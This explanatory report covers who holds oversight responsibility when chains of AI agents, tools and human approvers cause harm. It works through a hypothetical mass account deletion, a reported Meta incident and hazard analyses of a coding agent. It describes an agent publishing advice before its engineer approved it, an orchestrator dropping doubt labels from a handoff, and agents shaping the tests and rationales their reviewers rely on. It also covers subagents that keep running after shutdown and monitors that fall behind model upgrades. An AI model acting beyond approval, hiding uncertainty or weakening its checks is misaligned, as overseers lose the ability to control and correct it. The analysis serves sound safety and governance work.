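# Assigning Oversight Responsibility Across Chains of Tools, Agents and Human Approvers

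## How a chain of agents, tools and people works, and why responsibility becomes unclear

An AI agent is a language model that plans and acts over several steps by calling tools, meaning outside software such as a database, a command shell or an email service. Companies often use agents in groups. A person gives a task, one agent splits it up, other agents do the parts, and people approve some of the steps. A chain is the whole sequence of people, models and tools that turns a task into an action. Oversight responsibility is the duty of a named person or body to watch one part of the chain and step in when needed. Accountability means having to explain an outcome and bear its consequences.

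Responsibility is hard to assign because a chain can cause harm even when every link does roughly what it was meant to do. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) describes attacks in which authorised actions combine to cause harm that no single action would have caused. This can also happen without an attacker.

### The parts of a chain

The language model inside an agent only produces text. A surrounding program, usually part of a ready-made agent framework, sends the model the task, a description of the available tools and a record of what has happened so far. If the next step needs outside software, the model writes a tool call, which names a tool and gives the values to pass to it, such as a search term or a list of account numbers. The program runs the tool, adds the result to the record and sends the longer record back to the model.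 This repeats until the model writes a final answer or the program reaches a limit on steps or cost. The agent can therefore read a database only through the text that tool calls return.

One of an agent's tools may start another agent. An agent that splits a task and hands parts to other agents is called an orchestrator, and the agents it starts are called subagents. A subagent typically begins with a fresh record containing little more than the orchestrator's instructions. When the subagent finishes, the orchestrator usually gets a report rather than the full record of the work. A handoff is any point where work or results pass from one agent to another.

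People enter the chain at checkpoints, where someone or something can stop, change or redirect an action before it takes effect. In practice, the framework pauses a tool call, displays it and waits for the approver, the person who must consent to the action. Some companies put a model or a program in this role, called an automated reviewer. The approver sees what the framework displays, which may be only the last call in a long series.

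### An example: the duplicate accounts

Suppose a company that sells household goods online has many customers listed twice in its database. An engineer types a request to remove the duplicate accounts, and an orchestrator splits the task between a search subagent and a deletion subagent.

The search subagent treats two accounts as duplicates when the name and postal address match. It finds 1,200 surplus accounts. In 40 cases the dates of birth differ, and the subagent labels those matches "probable" in its report. The orchestrator copies all 1,200 account numbers into its instructions for the deletion subagent but leaves out the labels. The deletion subagent writes a single call to the database tool to delete the whole list. Company rules require a second engineer to approve any deletion, so the framework holds the call and shows her the command, the number of accounts and the words "remove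 duplicate accounts". She approves it, and the tool permanently erases the accounts and their order histories. The 40 doubtful accounts belonged to separate people, mostly parents and children who share a name and an address.

Several parties stand behind this deletion, and none of them had the whole picture.

| Party | Its part in the deletion | What it did not know |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Trained the language model that all three agents run on | That this company would use the model on customer records |
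| Framework maker | Wrote the software that runs the loop, carries the handoffs and displays approval requests | Which details an approver would need for this deletion |
| Tool owner | Built and maintains the database tool, which deletes permanently | Whether any given list of accounts is correct |
| Company | Connected the parts, gave the agents the right to delete, wrote the approval rule | That the list mixed certain and probable matches |
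| First engineer | Made the request without defining "duplicate" | Which matching rule the search subagent would use |
| Second engineer (approver) | Consented to the deletion | That 40 of the matches were doubtful |

### Three questions that people run together

"Who was responsible for the lost accounts?" could mean who caused the loss, who had the duty to prevent it, or who must answer for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* notes that writers often confuse responsibility with liability, especially the legal duty to pay compensation, and so overlook the other meanings.

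The standard test of causation is whether the outcome would have happened without a person's act or omission. This test doesn't help us choose among the parties here, because the 40 customers would still have their accounts if the matching rule had been stricter, if the labels had survived the handoff, if the tool had kept a recoverable copy, or if the second engineer had refused. The political theorist Dennis Thompson accepts the test but argues in *Designing Responsibility* (2017) that passing it makes someone only one causal factor among many. Singling out one factor as *the* cause also requires judging what we could expect of each person, which already brings in the question of duty.

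Thompson also addresses the excuse "If I hadn't done it, someone else would have," which is easy to make in a large organisation. Suppose the second engineer says that any colleague would have approved the same request. If that excuses her, it excuses each of her colleagues too, and nobody would be responsible. He therefore counts an act as a cause if it would have been necessary had no other sufficient cause been present.

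Duties exist before anything goes wrong, and in the example they leave gaps. The approval rule gave the second engineer a duty to check deletions, but nobody had a duty to check that doubts about a match reached the deletion subagent. Her duty is also less clear than it looks, because she had the power to refuse but lacked the one fact that would have given her a reason to. Thompson lets ignorance excuse a person only when it was neither deliberate nor negligent. Her excuse therefore depends largely on whether she could have opened the list and whether anyone in her position would have thought to.

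*Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022) draws on the political scientist Mark Bovens's account of accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify its conduct to the forum, which can question, judge and sometimes punish it. Applying this account requires settling who is accountable, for what, to whom and under which circumstances. The actor need not have caused anything directly. For example, a corporate officer may have to answer because of rank, or because the company can pay. For the lost accounts, the forum would include the 40 customers and probably a regulator.

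Kiener (2024) connects the three questions in *AI and Responsibility*. He argues that a person is morally answerable for a harm if they caused it and had a prior obligation to guard against harm of that kind, even if they were not at fault. His model case is Bernard Williams's lorry driver, who runs over a child through bad luck. The driver is not to blame, but he would wrong the family if he dismissed the death as nothing to do with him, and they may demand an account from him. By this standard, the second engineer is answerable even if she did everything one could ask. Her answer may simply be that the screen showed her a command and a number, and did not mark any account as doubtful.

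Only the first question applies to the agents. The orchestrator helped cause the loss by omitting the labels, but it cannot owe the customers anything or bear a penalty. Cooper and colleagues report that the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum compared blaming a computer to blaming a bullet, which plays a causal part in a shooting without intending anything.

### The problem of many hands

Thompson (1980), in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, called the oldest of these difficulties "the problem of many hands". So many officials contribute in so many ways to a government decision that it is hard to hold any of them morally responsible. He thought the two usual responses, assigning responsibility by rank and spreading it over the whole group, distort the idea of responsibility. He preferred to judge each official personally, by what the official caused and willed, and to examine the excuses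 one at a time.

By 2017 Thompson had conceded that the harm can exceed the sum of the individual faults, even after everyone has received a fair share of blame. The duplicate accounts are a small example. The loose request, the incomplete handoff and the quick approval were all minor lapses, but together they led to 40 people losing their accounts and purchase histories. Thompson's remedy is to name overseers in advance who must monitor the organisation's structure and get its defects fixed. If they neglect this, it is clear who is to blame, even when many people contributed to the disaster. He admits that overseers need both independence and knowledge, and that the two conflict because much of the useful knowledge comes from friendly colleagues inside the organisation. He also acknowledges the irony of adding more people to solve a problem caused by having too many involved.

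Nissenbaum applied the problem of many hands to computing in her 1996 article *Accountability in a Computerized Society*. As Cooper and colleagues restate it, she found the problem at four levels. First, software comes from institutions where no one person makes all the development decisions. Second, separate groups within them write separate modules, often on top of code from elsewhere. Third, the finished system depends on other systems, which may be unreliable. Fourth, hardware may be at fault as well as code. The first three are easy to find in the duplicate-accounts chain. Cooper and colleagues add that machine learning makes the problem recursive, since a system may include a pre-trained model that is the product of many hands. They are fairly optimistic, though, and call tracing such harms a technical challenge that people can address.

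Nissenbaum described three further barriers to accountability: people treat bugs as inevitable, they blame the computer, and software makers own their products while disclaiming liability for them. The first has grown stronger with machine learning. A bug could once embarrass a company, but Cooper and colleagues point out that many experts regard misclassification as an ordinary feature of a statistical system. Forty wrong matches in 1,200 is an error rate of about 3 percent, which the company might call good performance, but that rate doesn't explain why the tool permanently deleted doubtful matches.

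In Thompson's government offices and Nissenbaum's software firms, the division of labour exists before the decision. In a chain of agents, the orchestrator divides the work while the task is running, so a search subagent that existed for four minutes will not appear on any organisation chart. *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (Solozobov, 2026) argues that this splitting and delegating scatters the decision, fragments the evidence of it and leaves responsibility ambiguous. The argument is analytical, and its proposition about the effect of deeper delegation still needs an empirical test. It raises some doubt about Thompson's remedy, which presupposes a structure that overseers can inspect. But the company can fix part of that structure in advance, including which tools an agent may call, what a handoff must contain and which actions need approval, even if it cannot foresee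 how an orchestrator will divide a particular task.

### The responsibility gap

Having many people involved creates too many candidates for blame, but Matthias (2004) argued in *The responsibility gap* that for some machines there are none. His premise is that we can justly hold people responsible only for what they control, which requires that they know the relevant facts and can choose freely among alternatives. An ordinary machine's operating manual settles who has control by specifying what the machine will do. An operator who switches it on accepts responsibility for the results, but if the machine doesn't do what the manual specifies, responsibility returns to the manufacturer. Even a candle has an implicit manual, so a person who burns the house down with one is responsible, but the maker is responsible if the candle explodes.

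A machine that learns while in use breaks this arrangement. Matthias imagines an adaptive elevator that strands an executive for half an hour, so that he misses a meeting and a lot of money is lost. The operator gave no faulty command. The manufacturer can argue that nobody could have predicted this behaviour, because the elevator had changed its own parameters since installation in response to traffic in the building. The error is also not a defect in the usual sense, because a system that learns by trial and error has to make errors. Matthias concludes that society must either give up such machines, which he considers unrealistic, or face cases where nobody had enough control to be justly held responsible.

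The agents in the example need not learn during the task. Their model can stay as its developer released it, and the developer can test it at length beforehand, so one of Matthias's premises does not apply. His conclusion still partly holds, for a different reason. An agent's next step depends on the text it has just read, so no manual can list what it will do, and the first engineer did not accept a known set of behaviours when she pressed enter.

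The main objection is that someone always chose to deploy the system. A 2021 post by Machine Learning for Science argues that people commission every technology and should answer for it. Matthias anticipated this objection. He allows that a manufacturer might be responsible for *selling* a learning elevator without advertising its dangers, but separates that from responsibility for what the elevator did on a given day. He adds that there may have been no safer alternative, since some tasks are too complex for simple, checkable programs.

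That second reply fails for the duplicate accounts, because the company could have made deletions recoverable or had a person look at the 40 doubtful pairs, which is perhaps an hour's work. The first reply depends on how much a deployer has to foresee. Matthias requires prediction of the particular act. He says that knowing 97 percent of elevators run close to their optimum is no guarantee against errors, and so doesn't help with responsibility. Thompson requires less. An executive who pleads ignorance can be responsible without having foreseen a particular subordinate's specific act, as long as the executive should have known that mistakes of that kind were probable. Thompson's standard seems better for chains. Anyone who sets an agent to match customer records by name and address can expect some wrong matches and prepare for them, even without knowing which matches will be wrong.

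So the objection shows that someone is responsible, at least where the kind of error was foreseeable and precautions were available, but it does not single out one party. The company deployed the chain, but the model developer chose to release the model and the tool owner chose to offer permanent deletion. Kiener considers this normal and sees an abundance of responsibility where Matthias saw a gap. In Kiener's account, when several contributions are each necessary for a harm and only together sufficient, everyone who made one and had an obligation to guard against such harm is answerable, however small the contribution. A larger share may make the obligation to answer more pressing. Kiener thinks the real difficulty is the practical one of deciding what to do with so many answerable people. The 40 customers would face this difficulty if each party they wrote to truthfully described its own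 small part and referred them to the next.

### The moral crumple zone

In practice, blame often falls on one person. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, named this pattern after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. She argues that in a complex automated system, the nearest human operator can absorb the moral and legal blame for a failure they had limited control over, which protects the technology.

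One of her cases is the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where operators shut off backup pumps and newspapers reported human error. The operators did make the accident worse, but the control room gave them no direct reading of the cooling water in the steam generator tank, and the substitute they relied on misled them. Managers had known for weeks about the clogging that set off the sequence and had chosen not to shut the reactor down. Her other main case, the loss of Air France Flight 447 in 2009, shows how rules can also put the blame on the human operator. Under the certification standards, an autopilot works correctly as long as it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. If the failure then lies in the interaction between pilot and autopilot, only the pilot can officially have malfunctioned.

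The second engineer is in a similar position. The database tool deleted the list it received, the framework displayed the call, and the model's error rate was within the normal range. She is the only person named on the approval record. An investigator who checks each component against its specification will find that only she failed.

Elish argues that this is more than scapegoating, because the way the system distributes control deflects the blame. Blaming the nearest person is nearly the reverse of blaming the computer, which Nissenbaum criticizes, but both draw attention away from the people who designed and deployed the system.

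The pattern is not universal. With the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave massive overdoses in the 1980s, blame went to the manufacturer and its software. Elish points out that the technicians could learn of the malfunction only from patients' reports of pain, that the machine had plainly failed to perform as designed, and that the publicity followed months of inquiry. She expects crumple zones mainly where an accident is public at once, the operator could apparently have stepped in, and the equipment worked as its designers intended. Her evidence is a handful of famous, largely American accidents and the coverage of them, and she describes perceptions of blame, not legal liability. Her work cannot be used to estimate how often approvers take the blame unfairly.

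An approver can still be at fault under this idea. If the screen had listed the 40 doubtful pairs and the second engineer had approved without reading them, she would deserve a good part of the blame. Her share depends on how much she could see and change. A commentary on AIhub adds that people in her position do the steady corrective work that prevents most failures, while the AI gets the credit for the resulting reliability. She may have rejected a dozen bad lists in the months before this one, and the company may have counted those months as evidence that the agents worked well.

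## Mapping who controls what: hazard analysis of the whole chain

The company with the duplicate accounts could have found most of its gaps before the first engineer typed her request, by mapping who could direct whom and what feedback each would get. Safety engineers have a procedure for drawing such maps, which they use mostly for aircraft, weapons and cars. It is based on a view of accidents that Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, has developed over several decades.

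### Accidents as failures of control

Traditional safety engineering treats an accident as a chain of failures, such as a valve sticking, the pressure rising and a tank bursting. Engineers respond by making the valve more reliable, adding a second one, or putting a barrier between one failure and the next. Leveson (2026), in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, argues that this covers too few of today's accidents. Software doesn't wear out, and it usually causes harm by doing exactly what its developers intended in a situation where that is dangerous. She therefore treats safety as a control problem, in which someone or something has to keep the system within limits, such as a maximum pressure in a reactor. An accident happens when the parts together break a limit.

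In a control loop, a controller sends control actions to a process and gets feedback from it. The controller can be a person, a program or a management team. It has a process model, meaning its beliefs about the current state of the process. If those beliefs are wrong, the controller can give a disastrous command even when its reasoning is sound.

*STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) uses the loss of the Mars Polar Lander as an example. The lander's software had to shut down the descent engines at touchdown, and it relied on sensors in the legs to detect the ground. Unfolding the legs produced false signals. This was expected behaviour, but the software requirements did not mention it, so the software treated a false signal as a landing and cut the engines 40 metres above the surface. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2024) presents the same accident as a control loop, with a misleading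 touchdown signal, a false belief that the craft was on the ground, and a shutdown command that would have been correct if the craft had landed.

The same loop describes people and managers. In 2014 a reactor exploded at Shell's Moerdijk plant in the Netherlands while operators were restarting it after maintenance. They were warming it with ethylbenzene, which everyone believed could not react with the catalyst inside. Tests had once shown no reaction, but the catalyst's composition had since changed and nobody had repeated the tests. The ethylbenzene reacted with the catalyst and gave off gas. An automatic protection system then closed the outlet, as designed, to keep liquid out of the flare, but this also trapped the gas. Meanwhile the operators added heat, because they thought the reactor was starting too slowly and had no reading of how fast the temperature was rising.

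Leveson remarks that most accident reports would call this human failure and stop there, but her analysis continues up the hierarchy. The control software gave almost no help during a restart, when the operators most needed it. Managers let operators without the necessary experience write the work instructions, and no safety engineer reviewed them. Government inspectors mainly checked that the right documents existed.

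Leveson adds three management terms to the control loop. Responsibility belongs to the controller, authority consists of the control actions it can take, and accountability works at least partly through feedback. By these definitions, the second engineer in the duplicate-accounts example had responsibility and authority but not the feedback she needed. In *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems*, Leveson wanted accident models to go beyond assigning blame. A control map is much better at showing who should have had which duty than who must answer for a loss.

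### The Meta incident, step by step

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is the procedure built on this view. A March 2026 incident at Meta is a good case to try it on, because people disagreed about what had gone wrong.

The Information, a technology news outlet, broke the story from internal messages and an incident report. A Meta employee had asked a technical question on an internal forum, and a software engineer used an in-house agent to analyse it. The agent then posted an answer there without the engineer's approval. The advice was inaccurate, and a colleague followed it. According to Privacy Guides' *Severe Meta Cybersecurity Incident Caused by AI Agent* (2026), that colleague was the employee who had asked the question. For almost two hours, engineers could reach company and user data that they had no permission to see. Meta rated the incident Sev 1, the second-highest level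 on its scale. The Decoder's *A rogue AI agent caused a serious security incident at Meta* adds that Meta found no evidence that anyone exploited the access.

Meta's spokesperson stressed that the agent itself had made no technical changes, which Futurism read as shifting the blame to a human. An automatically generated entry in the OECD's incident monitor, *Meta AI Agent Causes Unauthorized Data Exposure in Sev 1 Security Incident*, instead attributes the harm to the use and malfunction of AI systems. Both accounts focus on one part that went wrong. An STPA analyst would first identify what the company wanted to avoid.

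**Losses.** A loss is damage to something that stakeholders value and are unwilling to give up. For Meta, the list of losses would include harm to users' privacy and exposure of confidential company information. The list excludes causes, such as bad advice from an agent.

A **hazard** is a state of the system that will lead to a loss under worst-case outside conditions. The hazard here is that employees can read sensitive data without authorisation. It existed for two hours, although according to Meta nobody misused the data. Distinguishing hazards from losses is useful because a company can control who has access to data but can only partly control what a malicious employee would do with it. Leveson and Thomas recommend listing no more than about seven to ten hazards. None should name a component, and none should contain the word "unsafe", which would make the definition circular.

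The **control structure** is a diagram of who can direct whom and what information comes back. Each controller is drawn above whatever it directs, with commands pointing down and feedback pointing up. A command arrow means only that someone can send the command, and later steps examine whether anyone obeys it.

In a plausible structure for the incident, Meta's managers are at the top and set the rules for access to data and for what internal agents may do. Below them, security staff receive alerts and can close off access. The engineer directs the agent with written instructions and receives its analysis. The agent controls only the forum, where it can publish a reply. The colleague controls the settings that determine who can read the data.

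No arrow runs down from the agent to the colleague or to the data. The handbook has a separate category for inputs like the agent's advice, which are neither commands nor feedback. The spokesperson was right in the sense that the agent changed no settings and the colleague was free to ignore it. But the post changed what the colleague believed, much as the leg signals changed what the lander's software registered. To do this, the agent needed only permission to post text, not access to user data. A company that reviews only what its agents can do directly to its systems will miss this route.

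**Unsafe control actions.** The analyst now checks whether each control action could lead to a hazard in any of four ways: the controller doesn't give it; the controller gives it; it comes too early, too late or in the wrong order; or it stops too soon or goes on too long. The action need not be bad in itself, as publishing a reply is harmless when the reply is correct. The following table applies these checks to the Meta incident and separates what journalists reported from what is inference.

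| Party | Control action | How it was, or could have been, unsafe | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Managers | Set limits on agents and on changes to settings | Did not require consent before an agent posts, or before a change widens access | Inferred |
| Engineer | Instruct the agent | Asked for an analysis without telling the agent to keep it private | Inferred |
| Engineer | Approve or refuse the post | Gave no decision before the answer appeared | Reported |
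| Agent | Publish a reply | Published inaccurate advice, and did so before the engineer approved it | Reported |
| Colleague | Change the settings | Made a change that exposed sensitive data | Reported |
| Colleague | Change the settings | Made it before anyone had checked the advice | Inferred |
| Security staff | Close off the access | Closed it too late, after almost two hours | Duration reported, their role inferred |

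**Loss scenarios** explain why someone would take an unsafe control action, or why a correct one would have no effect. The colleague may have assumed that an answer on an engineering forum came from an engineer. The Decoder reports that the post was labeled as AI-generated, so the colleague could have known that a machine wrote it, but not whether anyone had checked it. The engineer may have meant to read the answer first but used a tool that had no checkpoint before posting. Security staff may have had no quick way to notice the problem, since an employee opening a file looks like ordinary work. They might also have closed the access correctly while sessions already open kept working. Other factors probably contributed, since Privacy Guides relays an employee's comment to The Information that other security issues added to the severity.

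A constraint is a condition that the system must satisfy. The analyst gets the first constraints by inverting the hazards. Employees must not be able to read sensitive data without authorisation, and if they can, someone must notice and close the access before anyone misuses it. The analyst then inverts the unsafe control actions in the same way. The agent must not publish until the engineer consents, and nobody may widen access based on unchecked advice. Leveson and Thomas warn against writing a particular solution into a constraint. "Add an approval button", for example, would hide the simpler option of taking the posting tool away from the agent. Constraints like these can be precise enough for software to enforce on individual tool calls.

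This analysis is easier in hindsight. An analyst in February 2026 would almost certainly have listed "the agent publishes wrong advice", because the procedure covers every control action. It is less certain that the analyst would have traced how a colleague acting on that advice could affect user data.

### Comparison with methods that look for a failed part

Three older methods are still common. In failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), engineers list each component and the ways it can fail. A fault tree starts from an accident and works backwards through the combinations of failures that could produce it. A hazard and operability study (HAZOP) takes a plant section by section and considers deviations from the intended design, such as "no flow" in a pipe. Slides from INCOSE, the International Council on Systems Engineering, separate unreliable systems from unsafe ones, because an unreliable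 system isn't always dangerous. They assign STPA to systems that are dangerous even though every part is reliable.

The duplicate accounts mostly belong there. An FMEA of the database tool would cover cases where the tool crashes or deletes only part of a list, but here the tool worked correctly and erased all 1,200 accounts. A careful analyst might add "orchestrator omits information from a handoff" as a failure of the orchestrator, so the older method can identify the problem. But it is poor at showing how much the omission matters, which depends on what the second engineer sees on her screen and whether the tool keeps a copy.

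The best evidence that STPA helps before an accident comes from a fertiliser plant. Leveson describes a 2022 study by Jamal and colleagues of the plant's carbon dioxide removal system. Before the system went into operation, a qualified HAZOP team analysed it and produced 436 actions. A hydrogen fire later broke out, partly because there was no requirement to close a gas supply valve under certain conditions. The HAZOP had not identified this requirement. An STPA team that did not know about the fire then analysed the system from the design information available before operation. It anticipated the causes and the corrective actions with less than half as many people as the HAZOP team and in less than half the time.

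This is encouraging, but it is one system in one plant, and the HAZOP had already missed the cause of the fire when the STPA team began, so on that incident STPA could only match or beat it. Leveson has also become more guarded. The 2018 handbook claims that in every evaluation STPA found all the scenarios the traditional methods found, and many more, at lower cost. Her 2026 paper concedes that very few scientific comparisons with HAZOP exist and that the published ones have methodological weaknesses. She thinks some of those weaknesses work against STPA, because the STPA teams were often inexperienced. The later assessment seems safer to rely on.

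With the older methods, engineers who know how often each part fails can calculate how often the whole system will. Leveson and Thomas object that the calculation assumes random failures, and that neither software nor people fail randomly. Even for hardware the results can be badly wrong. The maker of an aircraft's lithium-ion batteries expected a cell to vent once in 10 million flight hours, but two batteries malfunctioned within two weeks in 2013. A company that uses STPA instead gives up any estimate of how likely an accident is, but it can rank its findings by the losses they could lead to, because the analyst traces each finding to one or more losses.

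### Three methods applied to a coding agent

*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) applies hazard analysis to a generic AI company that uses a coding agent on its own software. It examines how people could lose the ability to constrain, audit, reverse or halt the agent's changes in time to prevent serious harm. The description of the company is assembled from public documents, and the paper does not attribute its exact arrangements to any real developer.

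Carlucci and colleagues ran three methods in parallel. One was Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis (STECA). The analyst reads a written description of how an organisation intends to run a system and records what the description leaves out. AI companies publish no single document of this kind, so the researchers compiled one from safety frameworks, reports on individual models and legislation. They extracted 21 control relationships from it, each with a controller, a control action, a process and a feedback channel.

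Four of the control actions had no named executor:

- maintaining the policy on what the model may access
- assessing catastrophic risk from internal use and writing quarterly summaries of it
- pausing, restricting or rerouting the model when confidence in it drops
- reporting safety incidents to the regulator

Five of the 21 relationships had no feedback channel, but two of those had an owner. For example, an executive safety officer can authorise temporary use of a model before its audit is complete, but the sources don't specify a channel for telling the officer how that went. Some of the technical barriers had a similar gap. The company has access controls, lists of permitted commands, restricted environments for running code and automated security tests, but no one in the record writes and updates the policies they enforce. Code reviewers look at one change at a time, so they are unlikely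 to notice permissions growing over many months.

Carlucci and colleagues also found a named authority to expand deployment but none to contract it. This finding is a little narrower than it sounds, because their own list includes restricting the scope of deployment among the safety officer's scaling decisions. The clear gap concerns models already in use. Someone can authorize early deployment, but nobody in the public record is responsible for scaling it back if trust in the model falls.

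A company may have an owner for each of these duties without having published the name, as Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge, so none of this proves that the duties are missing in practice. Not publishing the owner is harder to defend for the risk assessments and quarterly summaries, which California's SB 53 requires and outsiders should therefore be able to verify.

The STPA used three controllers: a software engineer, a safety and security team, and the agent. It highlights the stop command, which either the engineer or the safety team can give, and which can arrive after the agent has produced something harmful. The team may see the danger at once but lose time to its own decision procedure, or the warning may sit in a queue. Stopping the agent may also fail to stop the harm, because automated systems have already picked up its code or because processes it started keep running. The last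 possibility matters in any chain with an orchestrator, because shutting down the orchestrator does not necessarily shut down its subagents. These cases lead to the constraint that oversight staff must be able to detect and stop a safety-relevant action faster than the agent can carry it out. Where they can't, the company has to slow the agent or hold back its output.

The analysis produced about 250 loss scenarios. A language model helped generate them, and a separate instance of the same model grouped them into roughly 30 types. One type is diffusion of responsibility, where one controller relaxes because another is presumably dealing with the problem. This is Thompson's problem of many hands, identified while a company can still do something about it.

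### How ordinary work erodes checks

A control structure can be complete when it is drawn and still get worse over time. To study this, Carlucci and colleagues used the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM), which represents work as linked activities whose results vary from day to day. They looked for cases where nothing has failed but several activities are at the edge of their normal, acceptable range at the same time and the combination is dangerous, and they found four such patterns.

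The broadest hazard is a slow drift of many controls at once. Staff grant exceptions to permissions, remove monitoring rules that have never caught anything, and keep the review requirements unchanged while the volume of code grows. Each decision is reasonable, but they all come from the same pressures, such as productivity and tiresome alerts, so the checks weaken together. A company that counts on the reviewer to catch what the monitor misses may find that both now miss the same problems.

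A model upgrade can immediately make the company's monitoring outdated, because the agent's behavior changes while the monitor is still tuned to the old model.

In the remaining two patterns, the agent influences the standards people use to judge it. Over months, a coding agent writes more and more of the tests, documentation and surrounding code. Reviewers and later agents treat this material as the norm. Any systematic bias in the agent then ends up in the tests that should detect it.

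The agent also submits its code with a rationale, which the reviewer reads before the code or alongside it. Carlucci and colleagues argue that the reviewer then tends to confirm the agent's stated intention instead of evaluating the code independently. They don't attribute this to haste, and expect it to affect careful reviewers too. The second engineer faced a small version of this problem when she read on the screen that the command would "remove duplicate accounts", which was the claim she needed to question. The argument is plausible, but Carlucci and colleagues infer it from how the work is arranged and did not measure how strong the effect is. Experiments are needed to find out how often approvers miss such things.

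They also discarded two patterns. In one, the agent smuggled data out through side effects, which seemed unrealistic given the controls they had assumed. The other turned out to be ordinary software quality management. Discarding these is reassuring, because the method can generate almost endless suspicions.

### How far to trust the map

All three methods depend on judgement about where the system ends, who counts as a controller and which scenarios belong together. Carlucci and colleagues expect other analysts to draw different structures and find different hazards from the same sources. They regard this as normal for qualitative methods, whose value is that they leave the judgements open to inspection. That is a fair defence of using the method, but because results can vary between analysts, a company shouldn't treat one team's map as complete. It could have a second team draw the structure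 independently and compare the two.

Their inputs were public documents, which describe how people intend to work. This weakens the FRAM analysis most, because FRAM's users are supposed to observe the work directly. So the four patterns are candidates, and nobody can tell from the paper whether drift is under way at any particular company. The researchers also used language models in all three analyses, which may have skewed what they considered. FRAM also assumes that everyone is doing their best under imperfect conditions, so it doesn't cover an agent that deliberately evades its monitors.

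Carlucci and colleagues don't give likelihoods or a ranking by severity. They had no data on how often anything happens and thought estimates would give a false impression of precision. Someone inside a company, with access to its incident records and review volumes, would have to set the priorities.

Chains of agents make this analysis harder. In *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control in AI Systems*, Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) developed prompts for finding the causes of lost control in a simple loop. They list systems with several agents, and systems with no single controller, among the cases their work does not yet fully address. An analyst also can't include individual subagents in the diagram before the orchestrator creates them.

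Drawing roles instead of individual agents solves part of this problem. Leveson and Thomas draw two or three pilots as a single flight crew, and a company can similarly draw "a subagent that searches" and "a subagent that deletes", however many of each the orchestrator starts. The map is accurate only while the orchestrator stays within those roles. Deciding which roles it may create is therefore also a control action, and someone has to be responsible for it.

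### From the map to a list of duties

In the handbook's method, the analyst works out what feedback a controller needs by starting with its responsibility, identifying the information it needs to fulfil that responsibility, and then asking where that information could come from. For example, an aircraft's brake unit has to pulse the brakes in a skid, so it needs to detect skidding, which it can do from wheel speeds. The second engineer had to refuse any deletion of accounts belonging to separate people, so she needed to know which matches were doubtful. She could have learned this from the search subagent's labels.

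The company can assign responsibility by doing this for every control action and giving each one an owner and a time limit. The table below does this for the duplicate accounts. Every owner is a person, even when an agent carries out the action. The time limits are illustrative.

| Control action | Owner | Feedback the owner needs | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Define what counts as a duplicate | First engineer | A sample of matched pairs, including some with different dates of birth | Before the search subagent's list goes any further |
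| Decide which subagents the orchestrator may start, and with which tools | Engineer in charge of the company's agents | A log of the subagents started and the tools they called | Before the first task, and again after every change of model |
| Decide what a handoff must contain | Engineer in charge of the company's agents | A comparison of each subagent's report with the instructions written from it | Before the deletion subagent starts |
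| Approve or refuse the deletion | Second engineer | The list sorted into certain and doubtful matches, and whether the deletion is reversible | Before the call runs, with silence for one working day counting as refusal |
| Stop a deletion after approval | Engineer on call | A notice of the pending deletion and any late objections | During a 24-hour hold before the tool erases anything |
| Restore accounts | Tool owner | Reports from customers who can't log in | 30 days, while the tool keeps a copy |
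| Withdraw the agents' right to delete | Head of engineering | Counts of refused, stopped and reversed deletions | Within an hour of a serious error, and at a review every three months |

Several of these rows would have been impossible to fill in when the engineer made her request. Nobody was in charge of the agents or responsible for revoking the right to delete, the same gap Carlucci and colleagues found in the published frameworks. The tool erased accounts permanently, so its owner would have had to change it before anyone could restore a deleted account.

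The time limits are a separate problem, because a database can erase 1,200 accounts in seconds, faster than any on-call engineer could step in. She can stop a deletion only if the tool waits before running it. If the company won't accept a 24-hour wait, it should remove the row that assigns her this duty, which she is certain to fail, and focus on restoring deleted accounts instead.

The second engineer's row has a similar dependency, because she can judge the doubtful matches only if the handoff preserves the labels and the framework can display them. Until both are true, the duty to protect those 40 customers belongs mainly to whoever can change the handoff and the screen.

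## Permissions and checks where an agent uses a tool

The deletion subagent could erase 1,200 accounts because the database accepted its login. A database has no record of the task behind a request. It checks the credential sent with the request, such as a password or a token (a long string of characters that works like a key), and runs any command the credential permits. An agent can therefore do whatever the credentials within its reach allow, regardless of its instructions. Somebody at the company chose those credentials or left them where the agent could find them.

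### How an agent comes to hold authority

The easiest arrangement is to let an agent act as the person who started it, running on her computer under her login with all her permissions. This gives the agent many permissions that nobody thought about, because people have far more than they use. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites one vendor's analysis in which cloud accounts used only 1 percent of their permissions. An engineer who could delete the customer database but never has a reason to is a small risk, but an agent with the same login may try anything the login allows when it runs into an obstacle.

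Agents also pick up stored access tokens, which developers create so that programs can log in unattended and often save in ordinary files. The receiving system usually accepts a token from whoever presents it, so an agent that can read the file gets the token's full authority, even if the developer created it for another purpose. On GitHub, where programmers store and share code, one older type of token lets an agent use about 40 tools, 16 of which can make changes, in every repository the token's owner can access.

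A narrow token works for only one project or one kind of action and may expire within hours. It is safer, but someone must work out in advance what the agent will need, which is hard when the agent plans its own steps. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) observes that agents typically get uniform access to all their tools. Often there is also no developer to write an access policy, only a user who types a request and may know nothing about security.

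The choice of credential affects who looks responsible afterwards. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, Saltzer and Schroeder (1975) define a principal as the entity to which a system grants authorisations, and therefore as the "unit of accountability". An agent that uses an engineer's login is not a separate principal, so the system will record everything it does as her action. She is then already in what Elish calls a moral crumple zone, where a person is likely to be blamed for failures she had little control over.

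### Least privilege

Saltzer and Schroeder also set out the principle of least privilege, under which every program and user works with only the rights the job requires. Their main reason is that this limits the damage from an accident or error. They add that it leaves fewer programs to audit when someone misuses a right. If only one subagent can delete accounts, for example, someone investigating an improper deletion can start with that subagent.

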